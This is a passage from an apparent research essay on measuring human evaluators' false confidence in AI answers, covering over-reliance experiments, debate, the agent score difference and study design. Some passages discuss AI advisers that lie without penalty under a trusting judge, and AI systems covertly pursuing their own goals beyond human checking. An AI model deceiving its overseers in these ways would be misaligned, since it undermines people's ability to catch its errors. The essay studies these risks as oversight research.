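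In the larger of the two experiments, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each of two answers, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave final probabilities. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always; it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look into to check its answer.

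The lists did not help, as people with them got 73% of the questions right and people without them got 74%. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions about GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions with no help from AI also got 73% right, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

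Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident still after their research, including when the answer was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. Confidence rose this way even in the second wave, whose participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Finding no evidence against an answer justifies slightly more confidence in it. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and research turns up contrary evidence for 40% of its wrong answers and, misleadingly, for 10% of its right ones. People who find no such evidence should raise their confidence in the answer from 75% to 82%, while those who find some should lower it to 43%. Their average confidence across all of the model's wrong answers would then be 66%, lower than the 75% they started with.

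If people weigh evidence correctly, it will on average lower the odds they place on a false answer, whatever they believed beforehand. The artificial-error objection is therefore much weaker here, because it depends on what people had reason to expect. The average odds on GPT-4's wrong answers should have fallen during the research, but they rose. People were giving too much weight to whatever agreed with the model, or too little to the weakness of their own search.

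This result calls for caution because GPT-4 got only 12 of the questions wrong, and the internet may have happened to be misleading on those 12. Some of the rise may also come from being asked again, since participants were stating a probability for the third time and the experiment had no group who did so without researching. The research was also of some use, since people moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, and the odds they gave to the correct answer roughly doubled while they researched.

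Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) also question a more hopeful result. Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported that people who could talk to an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. In the conference version of their paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyse 399 of those attempts, all on questions of factual knowledge. People who reached the right answer had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best.

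That pattern suggests that people answered when they knew and copied the model when they didn't. Suppose a person is certain of 20% of the answers, and the model is right 65% of the time both on those questions and on the rest. Together they score 20% plus 65% of the remaining 80%, or 72%, without anyone examining an argument. Once the model also knows everything the person knows, this advantage over the model alone disappears. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people worked this way, because hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes even if they didn't. It also found no such pattern in questions about long stories, where people had little relevant knowledge.

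In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, participants knew the AI's verdict before they looked at any evidence. The fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* also tested displays without the verdict. Ten groups of raters checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with each group seeing a different combination of an AI assistant's search results, selected evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. Displays that included the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led to over-reliance, which was lower when raters saw only search results and evidence.

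The evidence display was the most effective form of help on sentences the AI was unsure about, while a different form was most effective across all sentences. The researchers measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and taking the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences with the least agreement, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while unaided people, voting as a group, were right 71.3% of the time. When people with the evidence display judged these 280 sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

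As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the displays with verdicts began to reduce their accuracy. Because the results measure accuracy, they show that people followed wrong advice less, but not that they were appropriately unsure. Even so, the results suggest a cheap experiment on false confidence, in which two groups see the same evidence but only one sees the AI's verdict first.

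### Whether a procedure rewards honesty

Recchia and colleagues' smaller experiment gives reason for caution about relying on a calibration score. In the experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with an AI, and half of them first read arguments for both answers. Those who had read both sides were more accurate when the AI's answer was wrong, but their Brier score was worse (0.376 compared with 0.329). The AI was right on three questions out of four, so people who trusted it scored well.

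A score that rewards trust in this way says little about whether people could catch an AI that started to mislead them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed the agent score difference to deal with this. It compares how far a judge believes an adviser who argues for the truth with how far the same judge believes one who argues for a falsehood. Let $p_T$ be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an adviser has argued for it, and $p_F$ the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an adviser has argued for that. Then

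$$\text{agent score difference} = \ln p_T - \ln p_F$$

If the judge gives honest advisers 80% and dishonest ones 60%, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is 0.29. The two probabilities need not add to 100%, because they come from separate conversations. The measure treats the judge's belief as the adviser's reward, so a positive value means honest advisers receive a higher reward than dishonest ones.

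In the paper's main example, the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, correctly answered more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so judges would also be right more than 90% of the time. But the agent score difference would be zero, because the AI would score the same for lying as for telling the truth.

Calibration can be just as misleading here. One judge might give 90% to whatever an adviser says, while another, after asking questions, gives 70% to honest advisers and 60% to dishonest ones.

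| | Trusting judge | Questioning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent score difference | 0 | 0.15 |
| False confidence, 90% of advisers honest | 0 | −21 points |
| Brier score, 90% of advisers honest | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| False confidence, 50% of advisers honest | 40 points | 15 points |
| Brier score, 50% of advisers honest | 0.41 | 0.23 |

While advisers are mostly honest, the trusting judge is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score, and the questioning judge is much too doubtful. If half of the advisers become dishonest, the questioning judge does better on both measures. The agent score difference does not depend on how many advisers are honest, so it is better for the questioning judge in both cases. It also gives some indication that the ranking could reverse, since an AI trained on the trusting judge's verdicts would have no incentive to stay honest.

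Rahman and colleagues' results show a similar split with real judges. Judges accepted a correct consultant's answer 84% of the time and a wrong consultant's 63% of the time. After debate, they accepted the true answer 70% of the time and the false one 30%. Using these rates in place of probabilities gives an agent score difference of 0.29 for consultancy and 0.85 for debate. If the consultant had been right 90% of the time, judges would have been more accurate with consultancy than with debate, but debate would still have given a much stronger incentive to tell the truth.

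The two measures can also disagree in the other direction, when a procedure rewards honesty but makes judges overconfident. In a debate where both sides speak at once, the judge hears the same arguments whichever adviser is honest, so $p_F$ equals $1-p_T$ and the agent score difference is the log odds the judge gives to the truth. Suppose judges are right in 84% of debates. If they report 84% confidence every time, the average difference is 1.13 and they have no false confidence. If a livelier style of debate leads them to report 99% every time without making them more accurate, the average difference rises to 3.12 and their false confidence rises to 15 percentage points. In practice, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer a version based on the Brier score, which avoids infinite values, but it also rises, from 0.92 to 1.33.

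That increase may be useful in training, because the AI receives a larger reward for being the honest side. But it harms someone about to act on the verdict, because wrong verdicts that used to come with 84% confidence, low enough to justify a second opinion, now come with 99%.

The paper's small test used 100 mathematics questions, and only the advisers had a calculator. Debate had the highest agent score difference of the procedures tested, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The judge was an AI, GPT-4o-mini, which limits what the test shows about people. When Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge the same transcripts as their human judges, it was consistently overconfident, including on the debates that had left people underconfident.

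## Whether false confidence is itself a harm

A judge who reports 99% confidence in verdicts that are right 84% of the time has 15 points of false confidence, but whether this harms anyone is a separate question. The fourth premise of the case for measuring calibration is that false confidence is a harm or a close cause of harm. People who accept this premise may mean that false confidence is bad in itself, that it causes bad decisions, or only that it indicates a bad way of forming beliefs.

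How directly a calibration score measures harm depends on how false confidence relates to that harm. If false confidence is bad in itself, the score measures the harm. If it is bad because of the decisions it causes, the score measures a cause of harm, and the amount of harm depends on what people do next. If it is only a symptom of careless thinking, the score won't detect careless thinking in people who don't show the symptom.

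### Who defends each claim

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defends credal veritism, a view on which inaccurate belief is bad in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, this view implies that any other virtue a degree of belief has must derive from its accuracy. Many philosophers would also count understanding or wisdom as basic goods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* reports that even they tend to think accuracy is an important part of what makes beliefs good, though it cites Stephen Stich as an exception.

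Accuracy in this sense is how close a degree of belief is to 100% for a truth or 0% for a falsehood, which is roughly what the Brier score measures. It differs from calibration, because someone who becomes 95% sure of a truth for a silly reason has gained accuracy whether or not their calibration improves. Under veritism, each confident error is therefore bad, and false confidence is bad because it makes a person's beliefs less accurate on average.

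In *Carving at the Joints*, Dunne and Kotsonis (2024) define an epistemic harm as something that makes a person worse off as a knower. They are writing about prejudice, such as a police officer's refusal to believe a witness because she is black, but becoming wrongly sure of something seems to fit the definition too. In *Against Epistemic Harm*, Meluvor (2025) doubts that any harm is purely epistemic. Meluvor argues that a harm has to make someone worse off in whatever way matters for harm generally, such as their well-being, and that on many theories of well-being a flaw in someone's standing as a knower does not make them worse off. Meluvor is also discussing prejudice, and accepts that it can have damaging effects on what people go on to believe and do.

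*Truthful AI* (2021) argues that the harm from believing an AI's false statement goes beyond the false belief itself, because beliefs influence action. Its example is an insurer's AI that wrongly tells a patient that their policy does not cover an effective but expensive treatment.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the main harm lies in how people come to believe things, more than in the falsehoods themselves. Fluent text makes people feel they understand something without having checked its claims against evidence. On this view, false confidence is a sign that people have skipped the checking.

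### When overconfidence costs something

Suppose that checking an AI's answer costs 1 and always reveals an error, and that an error nobody catches costs 10. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, skipping the check costs $10(1-p)$ on average. Checking is worthwhile if

$$10(1-p) > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 0.9$$

A person should therefore check whenever their confidence is below 90%.

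Now suppose that the answers are right 70% of the time. A person who knows this checks all 100 answers, for a total loss of 100. If persuasive wording makes the same person 95% sure of each answer, which is 25 points too confident, they check none. They expect 5 wrong answers and a loss of 50, but 30 are wrong, so they lose 300, which is 200 more than if they had known the true accuracy.

Equally large increases in confidence can cause a loss in one case and none in another. A person whose confidence in these answers rises from 65% to 85% still checks them all and loses nothing, while a person whose confidence rises from 75% to 95% stops checking and loses 200. Becoming completely certain after that causes no further loss.

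This looks like a problem for using calibration to measure harm, because a calibration score changes in all of these cases. But researchers testing a chatbot rarely know what its users will do with the answers, and users' thresholds differ. Suppose that an undetected error still costs 10, but the cost of a check, $c$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A person has confidence $p$ in answers that are right with a lower frequency $q$. They wrongly skip the check when $c$ is between $10(1-p)$ and $10(1-q)$, so their average loss per answer is

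$$\frac{1}{10}\int_{10(1-p)}^{10(1-q)}\bigl[10(1-q)-c\bigr]\,dc = 5(p-q)^2$$

The reliability term of the Brier score averages this same squared gap, without the factor of 5. Calibration error can therefore stand for the average loss across many possible decisions, though it may be a poor guide to the loss in any one of them. If most users' thresholds are close to 90%, the score greatly understates the damage from a change from 85% to 95% and greatly overstates the damage from a change from 50% to 60%.

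### Hard cases

Suppose a chatbot convinces someone that the Battle of Poitiers took place in 1346 instead of 1356, and they never use the date, so the error causes no bad decision. A veritist would say that the person's beliefs are slightly worse, but if only experiences affect well-being, the person is no worse off. It seems reasonable to call the error a risk of harm, since the person might have needed the date for a history exam.

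Errors about other people are different. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) discusses Basu and Schroeder's view that a prejudiced or hurtful belief about someone can wrong them even if nobody expresses it or acts on it, though one of the paper's authors does not find this intuitive. If Basu and Schroeder are right, the wrong depends on what the belief is about, which is not part of a calibration score.

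A bad argument can also raise someone's confidence in a truth, say from 60% to 95%. Their squared error then falls from 0.16 to 0.0025, and they will probably make better decisions. Only the claim about how people form beliefs explains what has gone wrong. In Plato's *Meno*, as *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue* recounts, Socrates says that true opinions do only good while they last, but tend to escape until people tether them with an account of why they are true. Someone who was persuaded by a bad argument may abandon the truth as soon as another person shows them the flaw.

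Calibration is a poor measure of this problem because a person can be perfectly calibrated without evaluating any reasons, like the judge who simply trusts mostly honest advisers. The agent score difference would come closer to detecting it.

Even justified doubt about an adviser can make someone miss out on good advice. Suppose an AI's advice is right 80% of the time, that following right advice gains 10, and that following wrong advice loses 90. A patient who was 95% sure of the advice is warned how often it is wrong, becomes 80% sure and refuses it. Four times out of five, the patient misses a gain of 10. But always refusing is better than always following by an average of 10 each time, because it avoids the occasional loss of 90. Someone who judged the warning by its most common result would wrongly call it harmful. The missed gains are still losses, and they arise because the patient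 can't tell which advice is wrong. *Truthful AI* makes the same point about audiences who can't distinguish an AI's false statements from its true ones, and so can disbelieve the false ones only by also disbelieving some true ones.

Good calibration does not protect people from rare disasters. If a well-calibrated engineer is 99% sure of each of an AI's calculations, about one in a hundred will still be wrong. If an error would be 10,000 times as bad as the inconvenience of checking, the engineer should check unless they are more than 99.99% sure. An engineer who skipped the check at 99% would be misjudging the stakes, but would have no false confidence. If no check is possible and the gamble is worth taking, an error is bad luck.

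Unwarranted certainty can be pleasant. Suppose a patient is waiting a week for a biopsy result, with a 90% chance that the lump is benign, and a chatbot convinces them that it certainly is. They may well be better off overall, since they sleep better and have nothing to decide until the result arrives. But the certainty becomes dangerous if it leads them to skip the follow-up appointment. A calibration score doesn't show whether the comfort outweighs that danger.

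The claim about decisions is the most useful of the three for a developer, because it explains why the same error can be trivial for one person and ruinous for another. It also implies that measuring an evaluator's calibration gives direct evidence of how an output affected their beliefs, but only indirect evidence of how much harm followed.

### Whether better-calibrated people make better decisions

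In *The ABC’s of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. About two thirds of them saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was well calibrated and more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Nearly 80% of people working alone were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

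Seeing the AI's estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%. Among people who were equally accurate without the AI, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more from it. People who were inaccurate and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. More confident people did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people did relatively worse where it was wrong. This is consistent with overconfident people ignoring good advice and underconfident people following bad advice.

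Calibration made no detectable difference to people's accuracy when they worked without the AI. This may be because Caplin and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 50%, so being 60% sure and being 99% sure of the same verdict scored the same. Confidence did affect accuracy once people could defer to the AI's opinion.

The gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.84 points without the AI and 3.86 with it. The researchers also estimated that the gap would fall to 2.30 if everyone were perfectly calibrated, because the least accurate people also tended to be the worst calibrated. This estimate extrapolates from a statistical model, since the experiment measured people's calibration but did not change it. Well-calibrated people may have used the AI better for some other reason, although allowing for their scores on a short reasoning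 test hardly changed the result.

The experiment concerned people's confidence in their own unaided judgement, not in arguments they had read, so it is most relevant to Li and colleagues' finding that people's self-confidence drifts towards the confidence of an AI they work with. If that drift leaves people overconfident, they may later ignore good advice.

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's calibration. In one of their three studies, 241 people predicted, without help from an AI, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group had to think of reasons why each answer might be wrong before rating their confidence. Another could bet up to 10 virtual coins on each answer. A third answered 20 practice questions, then saw the right answers and charts comparing their confidence with their accuracy. Thinking of reasons and practising with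 feedback reduced calibration error, but betting did not.

People in the comparison group, who had none of these aids, rated their own confidence as more appropriate than did people in the two groups whose calibration had improved. A developer therefore can't detect false confidence in evaluators by asking them about it.

In the last study, 117 people answered similar questions, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answers. The AI was right 75% of the time. About half had first done the practice questions with feedback. They ended up more accurate than the others and made fewer errors when the AI was right, but they made no fewer errors when it was wrong.

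Even the improvement may not be due to calibration. The practice also made people more accurate before they saw the AI's advice, so they needed less help from it. On questions where they initially disagreed with the AI, their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who had not practised.

The practice did make people more likely to settle disagreements with the AI by siding with whichever of them was more confident. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, and increased them when the AI was confidently wrong or hesitantly right. Ma and colleagues point out that the helpful cases should outnumber the harmful ones if the AI is well calibrated. But a persuasive model may sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. People who have learned to doubt themselves appropriately could then be more vulnerable to its errors, unless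 they also learn how reliable its confidence is.

Neither research team let people pay to check an answer, so neither measured the kind of loss described in the checking example. An experiment that let people pay real money to check both plainly and persuasively worded answers would test the fourth premise much better.

### Overconfident annotators

False confidence can also harm people who never meet the evaluator. Annotators are evaluators whose judgements become training data. In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when those judgements are too extreme. Annotators did the blood cell task that Hegeman and colleagues also used, giving the probability that each cell was a blast. Only 68% of the cells that novices rated at 100% were blasts, as were 28% of those they rated at 0%.

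The researchers used images with known answers to fit a correction for each annotator. It turns a stated probability $p$ into a corrected probability $f$:

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

An $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 pulls an overconfident person's answers towards the middle, and an $\alpha$ above 1 pushes an underconfident person's answers outwards. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$, 80% becomes 67%. A negative $\beta$ lowers all the answers of someone who says "blast" too readily.

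The researchers then averaged the annotators' probabilities for each image, labelled the image a blast if the average was above 50%, and trained image classifiers on the labels. The annotators in the first experiment were novices, and those in the second were users of a medical annotation app, many of them medical students.

| Accuracy | Novices, uncorrected | Novices, corrected | App users, uncorrected | App users, corrected |
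|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual annotators | 65.3% | 65.4% | 68.7% | 68.2% |
| Labels from the whole group | 81.6% | 85.1% | 88.3% | 96.7% |
| Classifiers trained on those labels | 86.0% | 86.9% | 89.2% | 96.0% |

Correcting the probabilities hardly affected individual accuracy because it seldom moved an answer across 50%. It improved the group's accuracy because an overconfident person has too much influence on an average. Suppose two annotators give a cell a 40% chance of being a blast and a third gives it 100%. The average is 60%, so the label is "blast". If only 68% of the cells that the third annotator rates at 100% are blasts, correcting that answer to 68% lowers the average to 49% and changes the label.

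Besides being too certain, the app users apparently tended to overestimate the probability that a cell was a blast across the whole scale, perhaps because people with medical training consider it worse to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm. In the second experiment, the uncorrected group mislabelled 35 of the 300 cells, all of them non-blasts that it had called blasts. Correction reduced the errors to 10, and much of that gain probably came from correcting this tendency.

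Epping and colleagues trained their classifiers on plain "blast" and "non-blast" labels, so the improvement came from having fewer wrong labels. It also doesn't show that the classifiers learned when to be unsure. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, warn that earlier studies of soft labels, which preserve people's uncertainty, mixed up the benefit of conveying doubt with the benefit of correcting wrong labels.

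The annotators' false confidence caused harm in these experiments only when nobody corrected for it. In the first experiment, correcting with about six known-answer images per annotator gave most of the benefit. A developer who collects probabilities from raters can therefore prevent some of the damage with only a few such images, without making any rater less sure. This doesn't protect ordinary users, who act on their own uncorrected confidence.

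### Too little confidence

Caplin and colleagues' measure of calibration and Epping and colleagues' correction both treat underconfidence and overconfidence as the same kind of error. Naming a measure for false confidence may lead people to worry only about overconfidence. Suppose a person is 80% sure of their verdicts and right 80% of the time. An AI then raises clever but baseless objections, and the person keeps every verdict but becomes only 55% sure. Their false confidence falls from zero to −25 points. A developer trying to minimize false confidence would count this as a success.

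Doubt of this kind can lead people to check answers when checking isn't worthwhile. In the example where a check costs 1 and an undetected error costs 10, suppose the answers are right 97% of the time. Checking 100 answers would cost 100 and skipping the checks would cost 30, but a person who is only 80% sure of the answers would still check them. Someone who loses confidence in a true belief may also stop acting on it or telling others about it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, whose work Meluvor discusses, as do Dunne and Kotsonis, argues that such a person may no longer count as knowing what they used to know. Dunne and Kotsonis list mistaken loss of confidence among the further harms that injustice can cause, and Meluvor does not dispute that such harms exist.

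The emphasis on overconfidence is defensible when a check costs much less than an undetected error. If a check costs 1 and an undetected error costs 10, needless doubt can waste at most 1 per answer, whereas misplaced confidence can waste up to 9. But if the only available check is a specialist's opinion that costs 8, the person should seek it only when they are less than 20% sure of the answer. Needless doubt can then waste up to 8 per answer, and misplaced confidence at most 2. If every checking cost from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the average loss is $5(p-q)^2$ whether the person is overconfident or underconfident, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct and $q$ is the person's confidence in it.

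Most people in these studies were overconfident, so it makes sense to look for overconfidence first. But this doesn't justify assuming that less confidence is always better, since some people in Batista and Griffiths' experiment may have been too doubtful. "Evaluator miscalibration" would be a more neutral name for what needs measuring. Developers who keep the name "false confidence" should aim for a score of zero and treat a score of −25 points as a failure too. How serious that failure is depends on the decisions people face.

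## What a usable measurement needs

The fifth premise is that researchers can measure false confidence well enough for the measurement to be useful. The simplest way to test this is to plan a study and look for problems. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model's more polished writing makes people more confident but not more accurate. The developer takes some of the model's answers, including wrong ones, and prepares a plain argument and a persuasive one for each. Evaluators read each answer with one of the two arguments, decide whether the answer is correct and say how sure they are. A smaller control group answers twice with no argument in between.

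### Getting honest probabilities

Paying people by the Brier score rewards honesty only if they care solely about their average earnings. Someone who dislikes risk will report a probability closer to 50%, because that narrows the gap between the best and worst payment. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize. In one version, someone who reports probability $q$ for an event wins with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $1-q^2$ if it does not. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of the prize should report what they believe, whatever their attitude to risk.

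Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule on students in Pittsburgh. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and students could win $8 by reporting how likely it was that the urn was red. The students had been told the probability, so the researchers knew what an honest report would be. When students could see how each report affected their chance of winning, many reported a false number, usually one closer to 50%. In an earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), the error rate was above 40% and 15% of participants were consistently truthful. When the researchers withheld the payoff figures, false reports were much rarer and were not skewed in either direction.

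The payoffs make a false report look like a way to protect against the less likely outcome while giving up little. A student who knows the urn has an 80% chance of being red and reports 80% wins 96% of the time if it is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% changes the figures for red and blue to 91% and 51%. The chance of winning if the urn is blue rises by 15 points, while the overall chance falls by only one point.

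This tendency could hide false confidence. Suppose people report numbers halfway between their real confidence and 50%, and a persuasive argument raises their real confidence from 70% to 90%. Their reports would rise from 60% to 70%, half the real increase. Danz and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated a well-known study in which men were more overconfident than women. The difference appeared only when participants did not see the payoff figures.

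The developer could therefore use a proper scoring rule, tell evaluators that honest answers give them the best chance of the prize, and leave out the payoff table. Payment may not be essential. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which theoretically sound payment schemes did not always produce better data than simply asking people.

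The urn experiments show only that people will usually repeat a probability they already know. An evaluator who has just read a convincing argument has the harder task of turning a feeling into a number. A few practice questions about urns or dice would show whether evaluators can use the scale. Practice on questions like those in the study would be risky, because feedback on them can reduce the overconfidence the study is meant to measure.

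Asking for a probability may also change the verdict, as it seems to have done in one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. To check, the developer can ask some evaluators only for a verdict. If they approve right and wrong answers at the same rates as the other evaluators, asking about confidence probably did little harm.

### Holding the facts constant

Giving the plain and persuasive arguments the same facts isolates the effect of wording, but wording may not be the main way AI persuades people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) cites large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which how rich a model's replies were in facts mattered more than personalisation or model size. A study that holds the facts constant could find that wording has almost no effect and miss a large effect from the selection of facts.

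The developer should therefore add a third kind of argument, in which the model may use any supporting facts. Comparing this with the persuasive argument that uses the fixed facts shows the effect of the extra facts. Someone has to check these facts, because some will be false. If true but one-sided facts raise confidence as much as false ones do, fact-checking the model's output will not solve the problem.

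### How many people and how many answers

Suppose each evaluator judges $m$ answers, half with a plain argument and half with a persuasive one. The gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one) varies widely from one judgement to the next, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.47 if evaluators are right about 70% of the time. People also differ in how strongly the persuasive wording affects them, and a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.10 is a reasonable guess. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs roughly

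$$N = \frac{7.85}{\delta^2}\left(\frac{4\sigma^2}{m} + \tau^2\right)$$

evaluators. For an effect of 5 percentage points, $\delta$ is 0.05.

| Judgements per evaluator | Evaluators | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 310 | 3,100 |
| 20 | 170 | 3,400 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 80 | 65 | 5,200 |

If each person makes more judgements, the study needs fewer people but more judgements in total. At the three minutes per answer that Wen and colleagues gave their readers, 20 judgements take an hour and 80 take four, by which time evaluators will be tired. Twenty or 40 judgements each is a sensible compromise. If each evaluator saw only one kind of argument, differences in people's usual overconfidence would no longer cancel out. With 40 judgements each and a standard deviation of 15 points in usual overconfidence, the study would then need at least 350 people instead of 100.

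The formula treats all answers as interchangeable, but persuasive wording will help some answers more than others. Suppose its effect varies between answers with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the study uses only 40 answers, the estimate of the average effect will have a standard error of at least 2.4 points, however many people take part. The study then cannot have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, which requires a standard error of about 1.8. With 200 answers, about 155 evaluators judging 40 each would be enough. Many existing studies use too few answers. Recchia and colleagues' finding about confidence in GPT-4's errors, for example, depends on only 12 wrong answers.

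Half of the 200 answers should be wrong, so the study can measure how people respond to errors. If the model is right 95% of the time, the developer needs about 2,000 questions with known answers to collect 100 natural errors. Natural errors are worth this effort because users will encounter them. The developer should tell evaluators that half of the answers are wrong, or they will look overconfident merely for expecting a normal error rate. Since this warning may make them unusually suspicious, a second group should see right and wrong answers in their natural proportions. If that group is much surer of the model's right answers, the developer can't estimate false confidence in ordinary use by reweighting the first group's results alone.

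A smaller study can still answer the narrower question of how sure people are that wrong answers are correct. These answers are wrong whichever argument accompanies them, so the mix of right and wrong verdicts no longer adds noise. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each evaluator sees 20 wrong answers, about 70 evaluators are enough to detect a 5-point effect, ignoring differences between answers.

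### Where the correct answers come from

Measuring false confidence is most valuable where nobody can check the truth, which is also where it is hardest. Even experts' answer keys contain mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions supplied by specialists. The researchers initially marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems it had solved. The specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers matched the corrected versions. Its final score was 49 out of 50. An automated check also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

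If a study of false confidence had used the original key, a physicist who was sure of the model's answers to those problems would have looked confidently wrong. Errors in the key matter more as models improve. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the key has 50 errors unrelated to the model's. Grading with that key will mark about 69 answers as wrong, but 49 of them will be correct, so most of the confidence people place in these "wrong" answers will be justified.

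The developer should recheck every answer on which the model and the key disagree, and a random sample of those on which they agree, because the model and the key can share mistakes. The people rechecking should see the answers without the model's arguments. Otherwise a persuasive argument could fool them too, and the study would record the evaluators' false confidence as accuracy.

Random mistakes in the answer key do less damage to a comparison between two arguments. If evaluators are right 90% of the time and the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, 86% of their verdicts will match the key (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05). Perfectly calibrated evaluators will therefore appear to have 4 points of false confidence. The same 4 points will appear with both arguments, so subtracting one score from the other removes the error.

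Panels of experts can supply answers in fields such as medicine and law. If seven doctors out of ten favour a diagnosis, the developer can score evaluators' confidence in it against 70% instead of treating the diagnosis as certain. The main danger is that the doctors make the same mistakes as one another or as the evaluators.

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, now even for very hard problems. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, for which OpenAI released a formal proof. An evaluator could read a model's argument in ordinary prose and estimate the probability that the theorem is true, while a computer checks the formal version. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the prose. The wrong claims in the study should be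 ones whose negation has a formal proof, because failing to find a formal proof of a claim doesn't show that it is false.

Planted errors suit long pieces of work, such as the AI safety research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Researchers take a report they believe is sound, insert a serious mistake, have a model rewrite the text persuasively around it, and ask reviewers for the probability that the report contains a serious error. This works even if the researchers don't know the answer to the research question. But the untouched reports may contain real errors that nobody has found, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Researchers can check the second problem by also testing reviewers on old reports whose errors were found later. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the old ones, the planted errors are too easy to spot.

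Forecasting questions avoid disputed answer keys, because nobody knows the answer at the time of the judgement. An evaluator reads a model's case that a law will pass by March, states a probability and waits. The drawbacks are the delay and the fact that one event can settle many questions at once, so fifty questions about the consequences of an election may provide little more information than one. Forecasting questions can also cover some research claims, such as whether another laboratory will reproduce a result.

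None of these methods covers a question like whether an AI system is covertly pursuing its own goals, which may stay unresolved until it is too late to act on the answer. So the developer has to assume that people's false confidence on checkable tasks resembles their false confidence on uncheckable ones. The hard-easy effect gives reason to expect that false confidence will often be worse on the uncheckable tasks. Planting errors comes closest to the real task, because reviewers can read the same kind of report they would read at work.

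### Measuring without an answer key

Researchers can show that evaluators are miscalibrated without knowing any of the answers. Suppose they toss a coin for each evaluator and question to decide whether an AI will argue for "yes" or "no", and tell the evaluators that the side is chosen this way. Evaluators who read arguments for "yes" give "yes" an average probability of 75%, while those who read arguments for "no" give it 35%. Both groups consider the same questions, so the true share of "yes" answers is the same for both. The two averages are 40 points apart, so at least one must be 20 points or more from the truth.

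This method gives only a minimum, because both groups could be equally wrong even if their averages are equal. Telling evaluators about the coin toss is essential, because otherwise they could reasonably treat the AI's choice of side as evidence.

Researchers can't calculate a Brier score for an opinion about values, such as whether assisted dying should be legal, because there is no agreed correct answer to score it against. They can score the factual beliefs behind the opinion, such as how many people have used the law in a country that allows assisted dying. They can also ask people for the probability that they will hold the same opinion in a month, after reading the best case against it. If people say 95% on average and only 70% keep their opinion, they have 25 percentage points of false confidence in its stability. This test doesn't measure whether the opinion is a good one, since a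 stubborn person could score perfectly.

### What changes with practice

The length of a study can change its result, because people learn. In *Learning to Trust*, an experiment from March 2026, 200 people made 50 judgements each in a session of about nine minutes. They watched moving dots for one second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the answer was right. They learned immediately whether their judgement was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the only useful clue was the AI's confidence.

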